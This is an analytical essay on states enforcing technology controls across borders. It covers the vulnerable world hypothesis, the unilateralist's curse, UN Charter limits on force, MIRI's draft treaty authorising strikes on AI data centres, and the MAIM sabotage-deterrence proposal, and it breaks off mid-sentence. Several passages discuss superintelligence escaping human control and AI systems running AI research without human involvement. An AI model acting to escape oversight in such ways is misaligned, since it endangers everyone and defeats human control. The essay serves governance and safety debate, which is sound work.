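# Coercive enforcement of technology controls across borders and the limits of censorship as a safety tool

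## How states restrict technology beyond their borders

Cross-border technology control is when one or more states limit what people in other countries can buy, build, use or learn. The most common instrument is the export control, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information can leave a country or reach foreigners. States have also used sanctions, sabotage and air strikes, especially against nuclear weapons programmes. In the 2020s these instruments became part of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, because some researchers and officials fear that a single careless or hostile project in either field could do harm far outside its host country.

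Other controls restrict knowledge. Censorship, used here as a neutral term, means a state's ban or licence requirement on publishing, sharing or reading something because of its content. It may keep a weapon design out of a journal or a genetic sequence out of a database. Defenders of both coercion and censorship usually argue that voluntary restraint fails when one capable party declines to take part.

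### The weakest adherent

As an illustration, suppose that 20 states could build a dangerous technology, that all have promised not to, and that each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise. If the states decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one breaks its promise. Raising each state's reliability to 99% increases the chance of full compliance to about 82%. For a 95% chance that all 20 comply, each state would have to be about 99.75% reliable.

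The argument for compulsion is that if one violator can harm everyone, persuading nineteen of twenty states to accept a restriction achieves little while the last one goes ahead. This argument depends heavily on two assumptions.

One assumption is that states act independently, but real governments watch each other and react to the same crises. If all 20 states always acted alike, the chance of full compliance would be 95%, the same as for a single state. Suppose instead that each state complies with probability 99% in calm periods, which make up four fifths of the time, and 79% in tense ones. The average is still 95%, and the chance that all comply rises to about 66%, but failures are larger, with about four violators at once in a tense period. Correlation can also be negative, since a state may gain more from defecting when its rivals comply. In the extreme case, exactly one state defects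 each time, always a different one, so every state is still 95% reliable but full compliance never happens.

The other assumption is that one violator is enough to cause disaster. With the original figures, the expected number of violators is one. If harm grows in proportion to their number, the agreement prevents 95% of it, and forcing the last holdout to comply may not be worth a war or even a trade dispute. The probability of disaster is about 7.5% if it takes three violators and about 1.6% if it takes four.

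### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version of this reasoning. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He considers it lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

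Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

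Bostrom's types of vulnerability match the two assumptions about harm. In his "worse global warming" scenario, damage accumulates from many small contributions, so the world can tolerate a few polluters who evade controls. With a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he writes, it would be unacceptable "if even a single state" failed to monitor and control its citizens closely enough, even one that refused out of respect for privacy. Another type involves powerful states with strong incentives to do something ruinous, such as striking first in a nuclear crisis. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI might create similar incentives if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to a less careful one.

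Bostrom's general remedies are far more effective policing within states and governance strong enough to bind all of them. Under the hypothesis, states would not have to consent to this governance, because it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and he does not judge whether the remedies would be worth their dangers, which include despots whom nobody could remove.

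The main objection rests on those dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the hypothesis as leading to planetary surveillance and "pre-emptive global micro-policing", and they warn that emergency measures could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". This is a serious problem for coercion in particular, because a state strong enough to enforce a restriction often has commercial or military reasons to keep its rivals behind. But it does not refute the hypothesis, since the world could be vulnerable even if the state that claims to protect it is acting in its own interest. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that totalitarian control may itself produce people who want civilisation destroyed. His main example is a character in a novel, so this is more a conjecture than a finding.

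Other critics doubt the premise. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time, and worried that policy built around extreme cases would be bad policy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to be discovered, even under current institutions. He still takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A sudden discovery need not follow any trend, so Hanson's point is a weaker argument against the hypothesis than against acting as though a black-ball technology already existed.

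### The unilateralist's curse

Nobody in the next argument is hostile or even selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good, each of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error. If the step is in fact harmful, most will see that and hold back, but the one with the rosiest estimate decides for everybody. Where *p* is the probability that one agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one, and *N* agents err independently, the probability that somebody acts is

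1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 5% and *N* at 20, this gives the same 64% as before. In the paper's own example, the agents' errors follow a bell curve and the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero, so each agent wrongly judges it worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and would be 97% with 20.

The model fits publication well because one person can publish without the others' agreement, and nobody can withdraw what others have read. In the paper's example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Discussing the decision beforehand may not help, because sharing the evidence with everyone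 who has a say can itself leak the information.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, for instance by deferring to a majority vote or to existing law. They may also require a larger estimated benefit before acting. Under one set of assumptions, an agent who knows that three others face the same choice should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation, rather than zero. National law solves the problem only within a country. Between countries the problem remains, because the government with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. The argument for restraint in publishing then becomes an argument for control across borders.

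The chief objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that dissenters who defied their peers brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excess of deference. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, replies that the excess remains, with dissenters still facing lawsuits, lost funding and worse, and that a general rule of conformity would discourage them further. But the essay allows for caution about weapons technology, where it considers the potential harms widely understood. The case for restraint is therefore reasonable for specific, recognised dangers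 but poor as a general rule. The curse argument also assumes that scientists err independently, but those with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 of them may amount to far fewer than 20 separate chances of error.

### Means of compulsion

States that want others to accept a restriction can choose from measures that vary widely in severity. The table lists them from mildest to harshest.

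| Means | What the coercing state does | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and benefits | Offers aid, trade or shared technology in return for restraint | A target that values the offer more than the technology |
| Licences | Refuses permission to supply goods, software or know-how | A target that cannot get them elsewhere |
| Sanctions | Cuts off other trade, finance or transport until the target complies | The target's exposure, and other states joining in |
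| Cyber operations | Breaks into equipment and disables or corrupts it | Access to the target's systems |
| Military force | Blockades, bombs or occupies | Knowing where the facilities are, and bearing the retaliation |

Licences work best at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that only a few suppliers can perform, because controlling those suppliers controls the product. Licences can cover people as well as cargo, since US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Controls can also be extraterritorial, governing what people and companies do in another country. The US foreign direct product rule, for example, applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology. One draft treaty goes much further and would authorise attacks on AI data centres.

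### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter bars members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Because threats count, a government may breach the article by announcing that it will bomb foreign laboratories, even if it never does. Article 41, by contrast, lists the interruption of economic relations among measures "not involving the use of armed force", though sanctions may still breach trade agreements. The Charter predates computer networks, and lawyers generally judge a cyber operation by whether its effects resemble those of an armed attack.

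The ban on the use of force has two exceptions. The first is Security Council authorisation. Under Article 42 of the United Nations Charter, the Council may take military action if it finds a threat to the peace and milder measures are or would be inadequate. This needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and the agreement of its five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council therefore cannot authorise force against any of these five, which include the two leading AI powers, without the target's consent. The second exception is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

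Dangerous technology rarely involves an attack that has already occurred, so much turns on the difference between pre-emptive force, which answers an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force, which answers a danger that may arise later. The United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), the report of a panel that the Secretary-General appointed, accepted the first within limits: a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. For dangers further off, the panel looked to the Council. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, it urged the Council to consider early action against "urgent but non-imminent" threats, such as terrorist groups in pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. The panel also listed five tests for the Council to apply before it authorises force:

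- whether the threat is serious and clear enough
- whether averting it is the primary purpose
- whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that non-military options would fail
- whether the action is the minimum necessary
- whether it has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction

According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the imminence test is unrealistic because no responsible policymaker who knew of a planned nuclear strike would wait until it was imminent, and a threat's gravity and probability matter more than its timing. This criticism is strong for technologies that develop slowly and do their damage suddenly, because the harm may never visibly become imminent. But gravity and probability have to be forecast. If every capable state is allowed to attack on its own forecast, the unilateralist's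 curse applies to the enforcers, and the most alarmed government decides for all of them whether there will be a war.

### Objects and information

A reactor and a reactor design are very different things to control, even when both are dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The discussion so far has treated them as one kind of target, "technology".

The plainest difference is that a second copy of a file costs almost nothing, while a second enrichment plant costs roughly as much as the first. Nielsen describes how the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that a crude nuclear bomb was simple to make, apart from the plutonium and the explosive, but declined to explain further. A physicist who read the interview worked out a design from that hint. The remaining obstacle to such a bomb is the plutonium, which is hard to make and under international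 control. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima. But controlling materials fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" scenario.

Large objects are also easier to detect. Factories occupy land, draw power and need parts from suppliers. A person who reads or remembers something leaves little trace, so a state determined to stop it would have to watch people's private activity. Bostrom describes what thorough surveillance might look like: everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and the authorities can see whatever anyone types. The loss of freedom would be a bigger drawback than the expense, which he calculates at about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

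If controls fail, a government can seize a smuggled machine or destroy a plant, forcing the owner to start again, but it cannot make people unlearn a method. Someone else may also independently discover a secret that never leaks. Bostrom therefore considers censorship "at best a stopgap measure". It can still delay a technology, though sometimes not by much. Spies in the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union conduct its first nuclear test in 1949, but he notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. He also points out that the public record is skewed, since a completely successful suppression of a scientific idea might never appear in it.

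Managed access, a middle course between publishing and banning, gives sensitive information or tools only to vetted people. Bostrom's example is DNA synthesis: a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own machines. States can control AI models only in part. Developers train them on large numbers of specialised chips, which a state can count and withhold, but the result is a set of numbers, called weights, that can be copied like any other file. When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it, and a state that wants to reverse the release can do little except restrict the hardware.

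## A draft treaty that would authorise attacks on AI data centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement that would ban large training runs, put most AI chips under international supervision and let member states attack data centres that break the limits, even in countries that never joined. The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

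### From a magazine article to a treaty text

The idea goes back to an article that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to track every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used to train most large models. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he wrote, others should fear a breach of the ban more than "a shooting conflict between nations" and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary.

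Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented this as a preference for nuclear war. Yudkowsky has since complained that opponents invented quotations of him calling for "nuking datacenters", and his proposal was indeed for conventional strikes only. But in his article he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so readers who thought he accepted some risk of nuclear war were right.

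Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written in April after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He distinguishes attacks by individuals from the force of a well-run state, which comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so anyone can avoid it by obeying. He wants enforcement of an AI ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Attacks by individuals fail this standard, and he argues that they would not work anyway. If one company closed, its researchers would move to competitors and other firms would buy the chips. Data centres that were legal only in Iceland could still produce a superintelligence that killed everyone, so in his view only a law that applies everywhere can help.

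One reader agreed in a reply beneath the post that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but objected that states do not reliably provide it, because many of them also use force capriciously. Any treaty that authorises air strikes can fairly be judged by whether it makes punishment predictable, and a clear rule is not enough for that if the governments that enforce it can choose when it applies.

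*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to put such a cap into treaty language. MIRI's version followed two years later. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what legislation would help, and the institute responded with a draft treaty while admitting "We are not policy experts". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025)Set out the full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

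### The council, the thresholds and the chips

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run inspections and update the technical limits. Other parties could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and they expect the council to grow.

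The draft's central limits cap the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and use of approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

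These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the maximum. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The agreement would therefore limit new training to well below the 2025 frontier, although people could keep using existing models. The ceiling is low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

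To enforce the ceiling, the draft gives each party 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. By the authors' calculation, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

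Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to get AI chips. There is a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties, and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties of AI chips or the machines that make them. This could work because the supply chain has several chokepoints. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a crucial type of machine. Non-parties could still rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad. The authors see access to chips as an incentive to join, but withholding them also penalises countries with an AI industry that stay out.

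### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII covers what the draft calls Protective Actions. It opens with the claim that ASI anywhere would threaten every party and that self-defence may therefore require pre-emptive action.

A party may act if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at building or deploying ASI in breach of the agreement. The target does not have to be a party. The draft does not define credible evidence, and no body has to confirm it before an attack. Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at ASI, so the attacker only has to show the project's scale, not its purpose. This presumption is understandable because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can discover intentions. But under this clause, a government outside the agreement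 that trained a translation model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would be a legitimate target.

Force is supposed to be a last resort. It should come after measures such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception is wide, because the case for the treaty is that ASI might arrive quickly and without warning.

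The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes that disable or destroy AI hardware. Attackers must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use an operation as a pretext for regime change, seizing resources or taking territory, and they may not occupy territory permanently. When an operation starts, or as soon as security permits, they must publish a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping.

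An action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant chips or other assets, or when the attacking state decides that the threat is over. Other parties agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation or aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. Afterwards the council reviews whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the council can impose extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

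Scher and colleagues write that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, and that they made theirs explicit to strengthen deterrence and discourage misuse. Yudkowsky uses historical examples to make the same case. By one account, Hitler read Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 as conciliatory, and a similar misunderstanding may have preceded Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Article XII only partly meets Yudkowsky's own standard of predictability, though. A government can read the training limits in advance, although the technical body's director can tighten them with immediate effect for 30 days. But it cannot know which party will judge the evidence credible, or when.

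### The ban on research, teaching and publication

Limits on computation would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over five years, it would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A training run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods.

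The hardware limit would weaken at the same rate. To give the same protection after five years, the allowance of 16 H100s would have to shrink to about a fifteenth of one chip. By MIRI's comparison, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary home computers. The authors doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

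Articles VIII and IX are meant to prevent this. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body classifies such work as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. Parties must not assist or share prohibited research in any way, which expressly includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

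Teaching and publication are on the list because a training method is information. If a paper explains how to train a model with a tenth of the chips, any reader can use the method to evade a limit based on chips. The breadth of the list also stops a project from dividing its work among several countries so that none is responsible. Including teaching and publication turns a hardware treaty into a system of censorship, which has precedents such as the "born secret" rule in US nuclear law.

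Even a partly successful ban could make a large difference. If it slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the gain over five years would be about 7.6-fold instead of 243-fold, and the council could offset the smaller gain by lowering the limits. But progress can also come in large steps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own, and a secret advance of that size would come with little warning.

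Under Article IX, each country sets up an agency to penalise forbidden research. International checks could include interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to track, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. They suggest that states consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue ASI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban "one of our big question marks". He added that once AI systems do most of the research, interviewing people will no longer be enough, and inspectors will have to find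 out what existing models are doing.

### States that never agreed

The draft requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against non-parties, but it does not oblige them to enforce it themselves. Non-parties could fairly object that they never accepted the ban. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, yet the draft's Article XII treats non-parties as violators.

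A defender of the draft can reply that consent is missing on both sides. People elsewhere did not agree to bear the risk of someone's superintelligence, and a tenant who stores explosives in a block of flats cannot refuse an inspection on the grounds that he never signed the fire rules. This is a good argument for some right to intervene, but a weaker one for this agreement, because a neutral court can decide whether the tenant really has explosives, while Article XII leaves the equivalent decision to the treaty's parties.

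The terms of membership make the problem worse. A country that joins gets chips and possible exemptions for uses such as medicine, but no vote on the limits. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and remain open to attack afterwards. Using force against a country that refused to join would be easier to justify if it had been offered a real say in the rules.

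It also matters how much delay the use of force would add. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before another country caught up. But few other countries can make advanced AI chips, so denying them chips might extend those couple of years considerably without any bombing. Air strikes would matter mainly against a country that already had a large stock of chips or had smuggled one in.

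### Self-defence against a disputed danger

Article XII bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but training a model is not the armed attack that Article 51 requires. The draft uses the word "pre-emptive", but most strikes under it would be preventive. The agreement also cannot change the law by itself, because Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter duties priority over their duties under any other treaty.

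The best reply is that a training run could produce an uncontrollable system without warning, so the last safe moment to act might come months before anyone could show that an attack was near. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance of former rivals against an urgent common threat. But this reasoning depends on a forecast, and experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Abecassis and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything, while most put the chance lower.

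The draft's main legal precedent is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but that chapter gives the power to use force to the Security Council, not to individual states. Article XII lists an appeal to the Council as a preliminary step but does not require its approval. The agreement would be much stronger if it did. If Washington and Beijing agreed that a site was dangerous, they would need seven more votes and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom. Seeking approval would be too slow for some emergencies, and useless against a permanent member or a state that one of them protects. For other targets, it would provide a legal basis for an attack and a second opinion on whether the site was dangerous.

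Strikes on countries that have joined the treaty are easier to justify legally, since a state can consent to foreign force on its own territory. Lawyers dispute whether it can give that consent in advance and permanently.

### Two enforcers and no judge

The council has two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so each can block a finding against itself. If American aircraft destroyed a data centre in a third country on poor evidence, the council could not rule against the United States without the American vote. Surprise inspections also require consensus, so China could block an inspection of a suspicious site in China.

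In practice, the two countries would watch each other. The draft commits both to verify independently with their own intelligence services, and the technical body must give them all its information. Realistically, neither would sign a treaty that let others overrule it on a matter of national survival, and the Security Council has long worked with the same flaw. But mutual suspicion does not protect third countries. Scher worries that both powers might "siphon a bit off to the side" for secret projects. If each knew of the other's project and stayed silent, no other party could force an investigation.

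The review also comes too late to prevent a mistaken attack. Any party may attack based on its own reading of the evidence, which exposes the enforcers to the unilateralist's curse. A simple amendment could require a second state or the technical body to confirm the evidence before any attack, except in a real emergency.

### Nuclear-armed targets

Yudkowsky's test case is North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it would not survive the consequences. He also argues that fear of retaliation should not allow one country to break an arrangement that protects everyone.

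North Korea is an easy case because it is isolated and far weaker than the powers making the threat. Russia or India might reason that a country that gives in to one ultimatum will soon receive another, and that the coalition is probably bluffing. The draft's commentary cites the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

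Whether such a strike is worth the risk depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If a rogue data centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing ASI, and ASI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, then leaving the site alone leads to about 800,000 expected deaths out of eight billion people. If the strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills one billion, it leads to a million expected deaths and does slightly more harm than good. But someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that ASI would almost certainly kill everyone would expect about eight million deaths from inaction, and would find the same strike clearly justified. Much of the disagreement over his proposal comes from different estimates of how likely ASI is to kill everyone. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for striking, although a nuclear war could harm them too.

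Article XII would also apply between the two leading powers, the United States and China. If China found credible evidence of a violation, the treaty would allow it to bomb an American data centre, and the United States would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. Neither country seems likely to keep such a promise. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would be far safer than air strikes between nuclear powers, if engineers could secure them against tampering. Another proposal involves no treaty and relies on rivals threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

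### Projects that are hard to find

A state can only bomb a data centre it can locate. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 advanced chips easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A determined state could therefore divide a project among many small sites to make it harder to detect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run, and that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of development. They argue that physical inspections can often replace the missing technology in the meantime.

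The draft therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers and inspectors. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad, and a party would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours when the council called a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year. These measures would make cheating riskier but not impossible. A large secret project needs many workers, any of whom might talk, yet the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

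A project that needed little computing power would be even harder to stop. The paper concedes that a different approach to AI might require only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. The only targets for an attack under Article XII would then be ordinary computers in ordinary buildings. The agreement is most credible against large projects, which were also the most advanced when it was written, and it becomes less useful as projects need less hardware.

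### Authoritarian misuse

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. The group proposes to reduce the danger of abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Yudkowsky adds that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons.

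The nuclear comparison is reassuring about inspections of large facilities but less so about research. Non-proliferation has not required governments to stop universities from teaching most nuclear physics, while Article VIII could restrict much of computer science. The paper acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad. The comparison with an all-powerful company weighs a possible future harm against powers that governments would gain as soon as the agreement took effect. A government that already imprisons its critics could accuse a troublesome computer scientist of prohibited research and cite an international obligation to punish such work. The draft protects people who report violations but gives a researcher no right to appeal to an independent court against a false accusation.

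## Deterring rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty would need the United States and China to agree on a ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the two countries could restrain each other without such an agreement, because each can sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects and has good reason to. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable.

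### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If the state loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it might gain weapons that cancel other countries' nuclear deterrents, for example by revealing where their missile submarines are. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would see a threat to their survival either way and would act before the project succeeded.

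The path that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the leader would get so far ahead. At the time, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably have stolen an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. This shows that a decisive lead is possible, but not that it is likely, and governments may not risk a war over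 a possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did so.

### From espionage to air strikes

The proposal describes a series of increasingly severe actions. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage that steals a model or spoils its training. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

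They also think no state could fully protect a large project. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could sabotage them during construction.

Several measures are meant to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Rivals would discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a general one. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and would build them far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site followed the rules, which would protect trade secrets.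 The standoff is meant to buy time for better verification and is not expected to last for decades.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

A country can own nuclear weapons for decades under MAD without provoking an attack, because the threat is to retaliate only if it uses them. Under MAIM, pursuing the project is enough to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, though an attack on a project years from completion would be preventive rather than preemptive.

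*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is a cost the attacker pays either way. As an illustration, let *I* be 1 and *D* be 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, winning must be worth about 12. If the chance is only 10%, winning must be worth 910. Nuclear powers therefore discourage a first strike by making sure that enough of their weapons would survive it.

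Under the model's assumptions, a country that loses the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, has no such second strike. A rival that wants to stop the leader then has to act early, based on a forecast of what the leader's project will become.

### When the threat is believable

A threat to sabotage a project is believable only if the harm the attack is expected to avert exceeds its cost, including retaliation:

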